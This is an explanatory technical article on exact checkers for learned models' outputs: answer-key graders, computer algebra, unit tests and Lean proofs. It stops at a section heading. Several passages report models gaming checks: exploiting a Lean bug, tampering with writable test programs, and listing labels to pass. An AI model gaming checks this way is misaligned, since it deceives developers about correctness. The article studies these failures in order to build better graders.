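# Exact external checkers for the outputs of learned models: computer algebra, code execution and formal proof

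## What an exact checker decides and what it leaves to trust

An exact checker is a conventional computer program, separate from the learned model, that accepts or rejects the model's output by a fixed rule with no learned component. The model is usually a large language model (a neural network that produces text), and its output is an answer, a program or a proof. Several kinds of software serve as exact checkers. Computer algebra systems manipulate formulas symbolically and can compare two of them. Interpreters run a generated program on test inputs. Program verifiers try to prove that a program meets a formal specification, and proof assistants check mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Developers use all of these to grade models and to supply the reward when they train models by reinforcement learning.

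A checker is a function that takes a task and an output and returns accept, reject or no verdict. The task includes whatever the checker's rule needs, such as an answer key (the stored reference answer), a set of tests or a formal statement. The checker returns no verdict when it crashes, runs out of time or cannot parse its input. "Exact" describes the rule, which may still be the wrong one for the task. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), an audit of four widely used checkers for mathematical answers, points out that such a program extracts a piece of text, tidies it and compares it with the key under some notion of equality, and that each of these steps can fail.

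One small task will serve as an example throughout. A model must give a formula for the sum of the first n squares, 1² + 2² + … + n². The correct answer is

S(n) = n(n+1)(2n+1)/6,

which gives 30 at n = 4, as it should, since 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 30. Its wrong rival is

T(n) = S(n) + n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3).

At n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, one factor of the added term is zero, so T agrees with S (both give 0, 1, 5, 14). At n = 4 the added term is 24, so T gives 54 where S gives 30. Multiplying the added term by (n−4) gives a formula that also agrees with S at n = 4, and more factors of this kind can extend the agreement to any finite number of points.

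### Fixed rules, reward models and judges

Machines can also grade without a fixed rule. A learned reward model is a neural network that developers train on examples of better and worse responses so that it can score new ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a reward model for helpfulness that DeepSeek trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, with another language model picking the better of each pair. It takes less work to use a language model as a judge, by showing it the task and the response and asking for a yes or a no. Both methods can grade tasks for which nobody can write a rule, such as essays or advice, but their verdicts depend on many fitted parameters, and nobody can say in advance for which inputs they are right.

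*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, mentions learned judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model that acted as its own judge. Its score on an instruction-following test graded by fixed rules fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 training steps, while the reward it gave itself rose. As a judge, the model had drifted towards answering yes to everything. A fixed rule outside the model cannot drift like that, because training does not change it.

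*DeepSeek-R1* explains that DeepSeek used rules for mathematics and code mainly because neural reward models are open to reward hacking in large training runs. Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way that the checker accepts but the task's author did not intend. Rules reduce this risk but don't remove it.

### The ways a verdict can be wrong

A false acceptance, which most papers call a "false positive", is a wrong output that the checker accepts. One program in Xin's audit tolerated a relative difference of one part in ten thousand, so it accepted 10,001 where the key was 10,000. A false rejection, or "false negative", is a correct output that the checker rejects, for instance because the model ended its answer with a full stop.

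Coverage is the share of inputs on which the checker returns a verdict. The same tolerant program returned a verdict on 87.3% of the correct answers it received and failed to parse the rest. Any report of results needs a separate column for coverage, because a checker that crashes on every input never accepts a wrong answer and could otherwise look perfect. Training also requires a score for each missing verdict. If the developer uses zero, a crash on a correct answer has the same effect on training as a false rejection.

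A sound checker accepts only outputs that are correct for the statement it received, and a complete checker accepts every correct output. Either property alone isn't much use, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Comparing formulas character by character is incomplete because it rejects (2n³ + 3n² + n)/6, the expanded form of S(n).

A checker is sound only with respect to the statement it received, so it can still produce false acceptances if that statement is weaker than the task. Suppose a test runner evaluates a candidate formula at n = 0, 1, 2, 3 and compares the results with 0, 1, 5, 14. It accepts T, and this is correct for the statement "this formula gives the right value at these four points". But the author of the task wanted a formula for every n, and by that standard the acceptance is false.

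An exact checker still depends on a trusted base, which is all the software, hardware and human judgement that must be right for its acceptance to be reliable. For the test runner, this includes the interpreter, the code that extracts the formula from the model's response, and the person who typed in the four expected numbers. Proof assistants are designed to keep the software part small. MIT lecture notes on the proof assistant Lean describe its kernel, the small part that checks each proof against the rules of the logic, as the only component that one must trust, and call everything else "untrusted search". This is a fair description of how Lean finds and checks proofs, but one must also trust the person who decided that the formal statement matches the question.

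### Training on the verdict

In reinforcement learning, a model's behaviour is scored, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. For language models, the score typically came from a learned reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models, replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer and returns a fixed positive score if it is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. *Tulu 3* named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), while noting that earlier work had done the same for mathematics alone.

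Many developers now combine such rewards with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), still with a learned reward model, and *DeepSeek-R1* then ran it on rule-based rewards. For each question the model samples a group of outputs, sixteen in DeepSeek's case. The checker gives each output i a reward rᵢ, say 1 or 0. The training program then computes the output's advantage,

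Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage while lowering that of the others. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for straying far from a reference copy of the model keep the process stable. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO simply takes the group's average.

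Suppose that, of sixteen outputs on the sum of squares, four give S(n), four give T(n) and eight give formulas that already fail at n = 1. A checker that is right about all sixteen pays out four times. The mean is 0.25, the standard deviation 0.43, and S gets an advantage of +1.73 while everything else, T included, gets −0.58. Now swap in the test runner with its four points. It pays out eight times, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and S and T each get +1. Training now encourages T, to precisely the same degree as S, and the push towards S itself has weakened. (If all sixteen outputs had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.)

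DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps of 512 outputs each, or about 5.3 million outputs. Training raised its single-attempt accuracy on a competition mathematics test from 15.6% to 77.9%. But nobody reads five million outputs, so nearly all of them are assessed only by the checker.

### Why a learned model changes the standard of proof

The four-point test would work quite well for marking students' answers. A student who has forgotten the formula might drop the 6 or write 2n−1 for 2n+1, and the test would catch either mistake at once. Hardly any student would arrive at T(n) by accident. Honest mistakes don't depend on where the checker's gaps are, so a checker with a few narrow gaps catches nearly all of them.

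A checker's low error rate offers little protection when outputs are selected for acceptance, even by search without any training. If a checker wrongly accepts one wrong output in a thousand, and these errors are independent, a single wrong answer passes with probability 0.1%. A program that keeps submitting wrong candidates until one passes succeeds within 1,000 attempts with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 63%, and within 10,000 attempts almost certainly. The checker's error rate hasn't changed, but the search continues until it finds a wrong candidate that the checker accepts.

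Training also makes these accepted errors more common. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze this for a checker that never rejects a correct output. Let p be the probability that the checker accepts an output, and q the share of wrong outputs among those it accepts. Reward depends only on p, but the probability of a correct output is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and q rises from 0.1 to 0.5, reward increases while the share of correct outputs falls from 45% to 40%.

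Moya and colleagues prove that the developer can't detect wrong accepted outputs from the training records alone. Two situations can have the same checker, starting model and training program, yet every accepted output is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Correctness affects the records only through the checker's verdicts, which are identical in both situations, so no monitoring program that reads only the records can tell them apart. More records from the same checker don't help. The proof assumes that the developer has no other source of information. A person who works out T(4) by hand has such a source, and the remedy that Moya and colleagues propose relies on this kind of audit of accepted outputs.

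The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones. An honest attempt aims to create a valid proof, though it may contain mistakes and bugs, including bugs in the helper programs that build proofs. Malicious code is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system, and the manual expressly counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs as malicious. This classification doesn't depend on the model's intentions. If training rewards an output that exploits a gap in the checker as much as a real proof, the checker's builder should expect such outputs and choose from the manual's escalating series of checks accordingly.

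Even a proof assistant, the strictest kind of checker, has accepted invalid proofs. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), at least three proofs that DeepSeek claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs, were invalid. A bug, since fixed, had let Lean report success for theorems that had never passed an ordinary kernel check. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, placed the bug in Lean's front end, which reads the proof before the kernel does, so the kernel's soundness did not prevent the error. *LeanTree* (2025) reports that the smaller version of the model beat the larger one on some problems, and suggests this may be because only the smaller one had learned to exploit the bug. This is a reasonable guess based on the pattern of results.

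Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, writes in the slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that reinforcement learning agents "will exploit every shortcut". This overstates how often it happens. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, only two of eight models learned to tamper with a test program that they could overwrite, and the survey as a whole finds that the damage depends largely on whether the model can learn to trigger an error. De Moura's warning is still a better basis for design than the view of Dash and colleagues, who call rewards from symbolic checks and unit tests reliable and not directly manipulable by the model. A model can't change the rule if it can't write to the files that contain it, but it can still manipulate the verdicts by finding outputs that the rule wrongly accepts, and reinforcement learning is a fairly efficient way of finding them.

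### Three questions to put to any checker

An exact checker tests only the statement it is given, which may differ from the one in the task description. The four-point runner checks a claim about four numbers, even if the task description makes a claim about all n. Moya and colleagues describe a less artificial case, in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. Trained models often skipped the rule and listed the labels one by one, and these responses passed because the checker tested only whether the given examples were labelled correctly. Lean's manual similarly distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means.

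A checker's verdict may hold for only some inputs. A test covers the values of n that somebody listed, whereas a proof can cover all of them. The limits are sometimes harder to see. Xin's tolerant program rejected every off-by-one answer it judged when the key was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the key was 10,000 or more. Its acceptance of a whole number was therefore informative only for keys below 10,000, but an "accept" verdict does not show the user whether an answer falls in that range.

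The builder should list the software that must be correct for the checker's verdicts to hold, called the trusted base, and watch for conveniences that enlarge it. For example, Lean's native_decide command hands a calculation to compiled code and accepts the result without checking it. This is fast, but *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* points out that it adds the compiler to the trusted base.

What a checker decides and what it leaves to trust vary greatly between kinds of checker, because each kind turns the sum-of-squares task into a different question.

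| Kind of checker | The question its verdict answers about a candidate formula |
|---|---|
| Comparison with an answer key | Does the text of the answer, once extracted and tidied, match the stored n(n+1)(2n+1)/6? |
| Computer algebra system | Does the candidate minus S(n) simplify to zero? |
| Substitution into a defining property | Is the candidate 0 at n = 0, and does it grow by n² from n−1 to n? |
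| Unit tests | Does a program that computes the candidate return the expected number for each listed n? |
| Program verifier | Does that program meet its formal specification for every permitted n? |
| Proof assistant | Is this a valid proof of the formal statement that the candidate equals the sum for every natural number n? |

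## Reading a model's answer and comparing it with an answer key

Many developers who train models on mathematics grade each answer by comparing it with a stored key. The model usually writes pages of reasoning in LaTeX, the markup language mathematicians use for formulas, with n(n+1)(2n+1)/6 or an equivalent formula somewhere near the end. The grader must find that formula before comparing it with the key.

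### Finding the final answer

Developers make the answer easier to find by telling the model where to put it. In *CWM* (2025), a report on a code model also trained on mathematics, Meta describes prompting the model to put its final answer in a LaTeX box, \boxed{…}. A response received +1 if it contained exactly one box, exactly one marker closing the reasoning, and an answer equivalent to the key. Any other response received −1. The one-box rule prevents a model from earning +1 by boxing several candidate answers. A response also fails if it boxes 30 as a check on S(4) and then boxes the correct formula for S(n).

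The reward function in PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math* expects the answer between a pair of tags instead, and reads only the first pair in the response. If a response tags T(n) during the reasoning, then shows that T(4) is wrong and tags S(n) at the end, the function grades T(n). By default it also gives a reward of 0.1 for a wrong answer inside valid tags. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), an account of how Nvidia trained models on mathematics and code, describes a stricter grader that reads only a boxed answer that comes after the reasoning and gives no reward for format.

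A grader that doesn't extract the final answer before comparing it with the key can reject a correct answer because it is boxed. One strict script in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) rejected f(x) = 2x for this reason. In Xin's audit, a string-based checker accepted none of the boxed answers it received.

### Parsing and tidying

A parser then turns the text into an expression, a tree of operations and symbols. It must read n(n+1) as n times (n+1), for example, not as a function n applied to n+1. Graders of this kind mostly use SymPy, a free computer algebra system, for the algebra, often through math-verify, an open-source library from the AI company Hugging Face. The developer chooses whether math-verify looks for LaTeX, plain expressions, or both. The library runs on any of three versions of ANTLR, a general parsing tool, and its documentation recommends always specifying one. *AceReason-Nemotron*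 calls its combination of ANTLR 4.11.1 and SymPy 1.12 crucial for accurate results.

Many graders also tidy the text to remove trivial differences. When math-verify is missing or crashes, PyTorch's function deletes spaces, commas, dollar signs and some LaTeX spacing commands, then compares the strings character by character. LaTeX writes a thin space as a backslash followed by a comma, but the function deletes all commas before it looks for thin spaces. This leaves a stray backslash, so a correct formula with a thin space fails. Deleting commas can also make the function accept a wrong answer, since the pair 1,2 becomes 12.

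### Comparing text, algebra and numbers

A typical grader first tries the comparison that takes the least computation. cobi-inc's *Math Grader* accepts an answer if the tidied strings match. Otherwise it subtracts the answer from the key, simplifies the difference with SymPy, and accepts if the result is zero. For example, (2n³ + 3n² + n)/6 and n(n+1)(2n+1)/6 differ as text, but n(n+1)(2n+1) multiplies out to 2n³ + 3n² + n, so their difference is zero. For T(n) the difference is −n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3), so the grader rejects the formula that passed the four-point test.

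| Answer to compare with the key n(n+1)(2n+1)/6 | Do the tidied strings match? | Does the difference simplify to zero? |
|---|---|---|
| The same formula with extra spaces | Yes | Yes |
| (2n³ + 3n² + n)/6, the expanded polynomial | No | Yes |
| 2n(n+1)(2n+1)/12, an unreduced fraction | No | Yes |
| The same formula followed by a full stop | No | Only if the parser drops the full stop |
| T(n) | No | No |

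The right-hand column flatters SymPy a little, because no program can recognise every true equality between formulas of every kind.

Some rejections are deliberate. If a task asks for the mean of the first four squares and the key is 15/2, cobi-inc's grader rejects 30/4 because it requires identical text when both sides are fractions. It also rejects 60/2 when the key is 30. These are false rejections unless the question asked for lowest terms.

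Many graders also compare numerical values, so that a rounded decimal can pass. A grading function published on Hugging Face tries text, then fractions, then numbers and symbols, and allows for closeness unless the user turns this off. The usual test is relative. It accepts an answer a when

|a − k| ≤ t·|k|,

where k is the key and t the tolerance. With t = 0.0001, an answer that is one too high passes as soon as k reaches 10,000. The first 30 squares add up to 9,455, and a grader with this tolerance rejects 9,456. The first 31 add up to 10,416, and it accepts 10,417. HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution* documents a default relative tolerance of one part in a billion, which raises the threshold to keys of a billion. A tolerance makes sense for measured or rounded quantities. For whole numbers it should be zero.

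A grader that accepts an answer as soon as any comparison succeeds wrongly accepts at least as many answers as its loosest comparison would alone. SymPy would simplify 10,416 − 10,417 to −1 and reject the answer, but if the numerical comparison comes first and accepts it, the grader never runs the SymPy check.

### Time limits and errors

Symbolic simplification sometimes takes a very long time, so the grading library *SymEval* has a separate batch version. HKUST NLP's grader and *MathRubric*, a reward component built on math-verify, both have a default time limit of five seconds.

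Graders differ in how they handle failures in parsing or algebra. cobi-inc's program discards the error and rejects the answer. To avoid hanging, it also skips algebra on expressions with more than two distinct letters. It counts the letters of "sin" separately, so it rejects any answer containing a sine that doesn't already match the key as text. PyTorch's function compares the strings instead, so it too always returns true or false. The wrapper in CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier* returns a separate error verdict when the answer or the key fails to parse. This is the best of the three designs, because a developer can count the errors and measure coverage.

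A comment in CAMEL-AI's code says the answer key must be the first argument to math-verify, whose documentation also emphasizes the order. PyTorch's function passes the model's answer first, which may change some verdicts.

### Testing graders with rewritten answers

Xin's audit, a preprint of September 2026, measured errors of this kind without model outputs or human graders. Xin took 4,990 answer keys, rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, and gave each checker the key together with the rewritten version, as if a model had written it. For example, one half followed by a full stop is still one half, so a checker that rejects it has made a false rejection. Rewrites that do change the meaning, such as adding one to a whole number, expose false acceptances in the same way. The audit used 43 transformations and four checkers, which produced 307,420 verdicts. Software engineers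 call this method metamorphic testing, though in machine learning they normally apply it to the model rather than the grader.

Two of the checkers were configurations of math-verify, one that searches for LaTeX (the default) and one that searches for plain expressions only. The other two were a string normaliser derived from *DeepSeekMath*'s code and a cascade that compares text, then numbers, then symbols.

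| Checker in the audit | Equivalent answers accepted | Coverage | Accepted when synthetic keys are left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| math-verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | 84.1% |
| math-verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 57.5% |

The ranking depends partly on which answer forms and keys are counted. Xin writes that the checkers faced identical inputs, but the first column leaves out forms outside each checker's stated scope, so the string normaliser isn't scored on sets or unreduced fractions. Xin's figures imply that counting these forms for every checker would lower the string normaliser to about 87%, level with the cascade, and the plain-expression configuration to about 42%. The top two also swap places when the synthetic keys are removed, although Xin describes the order as preserved. The large gap between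 the two math-verify configurations remains in both cases.

The cascade's whole shortfall came from execution failures, including one on each of the 2,062 unreduced fractions. math-verify's default configuration accepted all of these fractions, and the string normaliser rejected them all. A model that writes 30/4 for 15/2 may therefore get a pass, a fail or no verdict, depending on the software. A builder fixes missing verdicts by repairing the parser and wrong rejections by changing the comparison, so one combined error rate isn't much help.

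Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the default configuration's failures and 74.1% of the plain-expression configuration's. Both configurations rejected the answer one half when a full stop or a line break followed it. These shares depend partly on Xin's choice of rewrites, since about half of the pairs tested only whitespace or punctuation. The failure rate within that group is more informative, and for the default configuration it was 37.2%. Stripping such characters from the end of the string before parsing it is one of the simplest fixes in this area.

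The cascade has a tolerance of 0.0001, so it accepts every off-by-one answer when the key is 10,000 or more and rejects every one when the key is smaller. It accepted 16.0% of the 1,287 off-by-one answers it judged, but that figure is an average, and the rate for any one key is either 0% or 100%. A test set with only keys below 10,000 would not have revealed the problem.

Xin, the paper's only author, trained no model. Of the 4,990 keys, 2,000 are synthetic, because sets and intervals are rare in the public collections. Real models don't produce the 43 rewrites in equal numbers. A builder can learn from the audit which forms a checker mishandles, but not how many marks a given model would lose.

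### False rejections on real model outputs

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters answer more than 250,000 problems four times each. They kept the 226,000 boxed answers that Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, had rejected, and had two language models grade them again. Both models judged the answer correct in 87,000 cases, or 38.5%. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of these by hand and found that 199 were correct.

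In *TinyV*, 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct, but the abstract misreports this as over 38% of all responses suffering false rejection. A false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that the checker rejected, so its denominator must also include the correct answers that passed. With about a million responses in total, that rate could be nearer 10%, provided that most of the remaining responses had a boxed answer and deserved to pass. In the training runs of Xu and colleagues, false rejections averaged about 20% of outputs.

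The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. Trimming punctuation would not have fixed most of these cases. If a model answers "n(n+1)(2n+1)/6 for every natural number n", the added words are true and harmless, but a rule-based grader needs some way to ignore them.

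Xu and colleagues' remedy is TinyV, a small language model that re-examines only the answers that Prime Verifier rejects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, with and without it. On a test of hard-to-grade answers, the model scored 68.7% when trained with TinyV and 58.6% when trained without it. On three ordinary mathematics tests, training with TinyV changed the score by between −1.2 and +1.0 points. For a second model, already specialised in mathematics, the score rose by 6.4 points on the hard-to-grade test and changed by between −1.0 and +4.8 points on the others. The clear benefit is therefore on answers that are hard to grade by rules. But because a learned model now decides whether to accept some answers, the combination is no longer an exact checker.

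Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, studied even harder answers, including matrices, sets, inequalities and piecewise functions. They compared math-verify with model-based checkers on 168 answers that people had labelled. math-verify agreed with the labels on ten answers (5.95%), OpenAI's o3 on 94.05%, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, on 95.24%.

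The selection of cases explains most of math-verify's poor result. Aggarwal and colleagues sampled only answers on which math-verify and o3 had disagreed. Exactly one of the two was right each time, so their accuracies had to add up to 100%. The comparison is good evidence that o3 is usually right when the two disagree on such answers, but the 168 cases don't show how often they disagree.

math-verify's errors on these cases went both ways. Its precision and recall imply 88 false acceptances and 70 false rejections, though the even split owes something to the sampling, which took 100 disagreements in each direction. One false rejection involved −4ni and −4in, where the key had the imaginary unit in upright type. Another involved two infinite products that differed in the name of the index and in a few introductory words.

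Aggarwal and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with different checkers. On problems with mostly numerical answers, it averaged 28.7% across their tests when math-verify supplied the reward and 30.5% when GPT-OSS-120B did. On problems whose answers were complicated objects, the averages were 16.3% and 31.8%. The second gap may overstate GPT-OSS-120B's advantage, because the answer keys for those problems were majority votes among its own answers. A smaller model that its developers had trained specifically to check answers did worse than math-verify. It agreed with 82.7% of the human labels, but when it supplied the reward on the complicated objects, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 9.5%, below the 13.3% it had scored before any training.

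There is therefore little reason to replace an exact checker when the answers are whole numbers. The case for using a strong model as judge is much better when the answers are complicated objects, but these judges also make errors. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, for example, o3 gave credit for sets that were only partly correct.

### Accepting when either of two checkers accepts

A developer can also reduce false rejections by combining two exact checkers. Meta did this for *CWM*, where an answer counts as correct if either a custom checker or math-verify accepts it. *CWM* explains that it relies on such heuristics because mathematical expressions have no general normal form, meaning a standard form into which a program could convert all equivalent expressions. A single checker may therefore miss some equivalent answers, but two checkers that miss different ones will together recognise more than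 either does alone.

The combined checker rejects a correct answer only when both parts do, so its false rejection rate is at most the lower of their two rates. Xin's figures allow a rough estimate of the gain for a similar pair. math-verify's default configuration rejected 20.1% of the equivalent answers, and the string normaliser rejected 13.0%, counting forms outside its stated scope. Their verdicts differed on 31.4%. If x is the percentage that both rejected, then 20.1 + 13.0 − 2x = 31.4, so x is about 0.9. Accepting an answer when either checker accepted it would have cut false rejections to under 1%, at least on Xin's artificial variants.

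Under the either-or rule, the combined false acceptance rate is at least the larger of the two checkers' rates and can be as high as their sum. If the cascade from Xin's audit is one of the checkers, the pair accepts 10,417 for 10,416 however strict the other checker is. A model in training can then exploit gaps in either checker. The rule is a good choice when both checkers rarely accept wrong answers and they reject correct ones for different reasons, and a developer should test for both conditions before adopting it. Requiring both checkers to accept instead reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Meta's overall design is strict about the number of boxed answers but lenient about their contents.

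### What to publish about a grader

The two configurations of math-verify gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the equivalent answers in Xin's audit, so naming only the library does not fully identify the grader. The version matters too, since Kydlíček (2025), in *HuggingFace library for verifying mathematical answers*, lists seventeen releases between January 2025 and January 2026.

A usable description of a grader gives its name and version and the versions of ANTLR and SymPy it uses, as *AceReason-Nemotron* does. It states which box or tag counts, whether the grader takes the first or the last, and whether it parses LaTeX, plain expressions or both. It gives the relative and absolute numerical tolerance and states whether this applies to whole numbers. It also reports the time limit, the coverage, and how the developer scored answers that received no verdict. If a grader returns verdicts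 on 87% of answers and missing verdicts count as wrong, a model that scores 80% could have a true accuracy as high as 93%, even if every returned verdict was right.

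## What a computer algebra system's verdict of equality means

A program can check an answer by subtracting it from the key and looking for zero, because two expressions are equal for all values of their variables exactly when their difference is zero for all those values. SymPy's tutorial recommends this procedure but calls it "not infallible". How much an acceptance proves depends on how the program arrived at the zero and which functions appear in the formulas.

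In *Mathematical equality of objects or expression in SymPy*, Dhingra (2016) asked SymPy's mailing list how to test equality. The computer algebra specialist Richard Fateman replied that simplifying A − B is a stronger test than simplifying A and B separately and comparing the results. A program that simplifies them separately may leave one factored and the other expanded, whereas matching terms can cancel when it simplifies the difference.

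### Rewriting, canonical forms and numerical evaluation

A computer algebra system applies rewriting rules to expressions, such as replacing x + x by 2x, or sin²x + cos²x by 1. If every rule preserves the expression's value and the system reduces A − B to 0, the steps prove that A = B. If it stops at anything else, it has usually proved nothing, because a different sequence of steps might have reached 0. According to SymPy's FAQ, its == operator compares the form of two expressions after only a little automatic simplification, so it returns False for a(1+b) and a + ab.

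Some classes of expressions have a canonical form, which is identical for all expressions with the same value. A program can convert two such expressions to this form and compare the results, and either verdict, equal or unequal, is conclusive.

The system can also evaluate A − B numerically at a sample point. A single value further from zero than the possible rounding error proves that A and B are different. For example, T(4) − S(4) is 24, so T and S are different. A value at or near zero is much weaker evidence that A and B are equal. *Finite models for positive combinatorial and exponential algebra* (2024) gives the example of π + 20 and e^π, which both round to 23.14 and differ by less than 0.001. A grader with a relative tolerance of 0.0001 would accept one for the other.

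| What the program finds | What follows about A and B |
|---|---|
| Rewriting turns A − B into 0 | Equal, if every rule was valid for the permitted values of the variables |
| Rewriting stops at something else, and the result is not in canonical form | Not decided |
| A − B is clearly not 0 at one permitted point | Different |
| A − B is 0 to fifty digits at several points | Not decided |

SymPy's equals method combines simplification with numerical evaluation and returns True, False or None, where None means it could not decide. SymPy's reference manual describes the same logic for a related method that tests whether an expression is constant. That method evaluates the expression at two random points. If the values differ, the expression is not constant. Equal values are inconclusive, so the method then differentiates the expression and checks whether the derivative is zero.

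It is less clear how far to trust equals when it returns True. In the discussion that Dhingra started, the SymPy developer Aaron Meurer wrote that this result could be wrong, since random numerical tests don't prove equality. Another developer, Chris Smith, replied that equals was never meant to return True in doubtful cases, and Meurer conceded that he might have misremembered. The tutorial still describes the method as a numerical comparison at random points, while the reference manual mentions both simplification and numerical tests. Anyone building a grader should therefore treat a True from equals as strong evidence, not proof.

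### What a grader does when the system cannot decide

A computer algebra system can also fail to decide equality for expressions that are equal. In *what does Equal and == do in sympy* (2012), Smith writes that, in the worst case, SymPy's `equals` method returns None after a wait when an expression is zero but won't simplify to zero. Mathematica, Wolfram Research's commercial system, behaves similarly. According to its documentation, the == operator uses numerical approximation on exact quantities only to show that they are unequal, and leaves the equation unevaluated if it cannot decide.

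Wolfram Research's manual page *PossibleZeroQ* describes a function that tests whether an expression is zero. One example is erf(ln 4 + 2 ln sin(π/8)) − erf(ln(2 − √2)), where erf is the error function. The difference is zero because 4 sin²(π/8) = 2 − √2, but the equality operator == does not determine this. PossibleZeroQ returns True based on numerical evidence, and a slower function, FullSimplify, proves that the difference is zero.

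Many graders can return only two verdicts. cobi-inc's program rejects an answer whenever the simplified difference isn't 0, so it treats "not decided" as "proved different". A developer can also do this by accident, because an if statement in Python, SymPy's programming language, treats None as false, so a line such as "if answer.equals(key)" silently rejects every undecided answer.

Accepting undecided answers would be worse than rejecting them, because a model in training could then earn reward by writing formulas too complicated for the simplifier. Rejecting them mainly pushes the model to write formulas the simplifier can handle, which is often harmless. It is better still to record the undecided cases separately, try a slower method on them, and report those that remain as missing coverage. SymPy's *Development Tips* similarly recommends simplifying the difference first, then trying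 `equals` if the result looks like a zero that won't simplify.

### Where a program can always decide

Polynomials with rational coefficients have a canonical form, which the program finds by multiplying out all brackets, collecting equal powers and listing the coefficients. From the constant term upwards, the list for S(n) is 0, 1/6, 1/2, 1/3, and the list for T(n) is 0, −35/6, 23/2, −17/3, 1, so the polynomials are different. A non-zero polynomial in one variable has only finitely many roots, so two polynomials that agree at every natural number must have the same coefficients. For the sum of squares, comparing coefficients therefore shows whether the answer is correct for every natural number, provided that the answer is a polynomial and the key is right.

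Exact methods also exist for explicit algebraic numbers such as √2 + √3, and PossibleZeroQ has an option to use them. Bjorn Poonen's survey *Undecidable problems* (2012) describes a procedure by the logician Alfred Tarski that decides a much larger class, namely all statements about real numbers that use only addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives and the phrases "for all" and "there exists".

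Exponentials take the problem to the edge of what mathematicians know. Poonen points out that nobody knows of an algorithm that decides, for all rational numbers r, s and t, whether

e^(e^r) + e^s + t = 0.

Numerical evaluation can show that such a sum isn't zero, but if the sum agrees with zero to a million digits, there may be no known way to prove that it is zero. Even the irrationality of e^e is an open problem. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie found an algorithm for deciding whether statements about real numbers with exponentiation are true, but it relies on Schanuel's conjecture, which is unproved and would rule out accidental identities.

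| Expressions or statements | Can one program decide every case? |
|---|---|
| Polynomials with rational coefficients | Yes, by comparing coefficients |
| Explicit algebraic numbers, such as √2 + √3 | Yes |
| Statements about real numbers with addition, multiplication and comparison | Yes, by Tarski's procedure |
| The same statements with exponentials | Yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true, otherwise unknown |
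| Formulas with π, ln 2, sine, exponential and absolute value | No, by Richardson's theorem |

### Richardson's theorem

Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide correctly and in finite time, for every expression in a fairly ordinary class, whether the expression is zero for all real x. MathWorld's *Richardson's Theorem* defines the class as expressions built from the rational numbers, π, ln 2, the variable x, and the sine, exponential and absolute value functions, using addition, multiplication and composition (putting one expression inside another).

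Poonen gives a modern version of the proof. It starts from a theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970: no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial p with integer coefficients, whether the equation p(x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has a solution in integers. The sine function makes it possible to restate this as a question about real numbers, because sin πx is zero exactly when x is an integer. Consider the function

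L = −2 + 4p² + G·(sin² πx₁ + … + sin² πxₖ),

where G is a positive polynomial that grows very fast. If p has an integer solution, every term except −2 vanishes there, so L is −2 at that point. If it has none, then p² is at least 1 at every integer point, which makes L at least 2 there, and a suitable G keeps L above 1 everywhere else. A program that could always decide whether L is ever negative could also decide whether p has an integer solution, which is impossible.

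|L| and L are the same function exactly when L is never negative. No program can always decide whether L is ever negative, so none can always decide whether |L| − L is zero. Finally, Poonen replaces the many variables with functions of a single x, such as x sin x and x sin x³, chosen so that together their values come arbitrarily close to every point. Richardson's own proof predates Matiyasevich's theorem and used equations with exponentials instead.

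According to *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965--1975* (2025), a history of the field, the theorem was somewhat controversial at the time because Richardson had included the absolute value. Without that function, his result concerns only whether E is ever negative. This distinction makes little difference to a grader, because √(x²) equals |x| for real x and square roots are common in mathematical answers.

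If E is not zero everywhere, a program that evaluates it at more and more points with increasing precision will eventually find a value that is clearly not zero. This search can therefore confirm any difference between two formulas in Richardson's class. No sound method, not even a proof assistant, can confirm every equality in the class, because running it alongside the search would decide every case, which the theorem rules out. So any grader that never accepts a wrong formula from this class must leave some correct ones unconfirmed.

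Such cases may be very rare in practice. The theorem shows that no single program can decide every formula in the class, but a program might still decide every answer a model ever writes.

### Testing polynomials at random points

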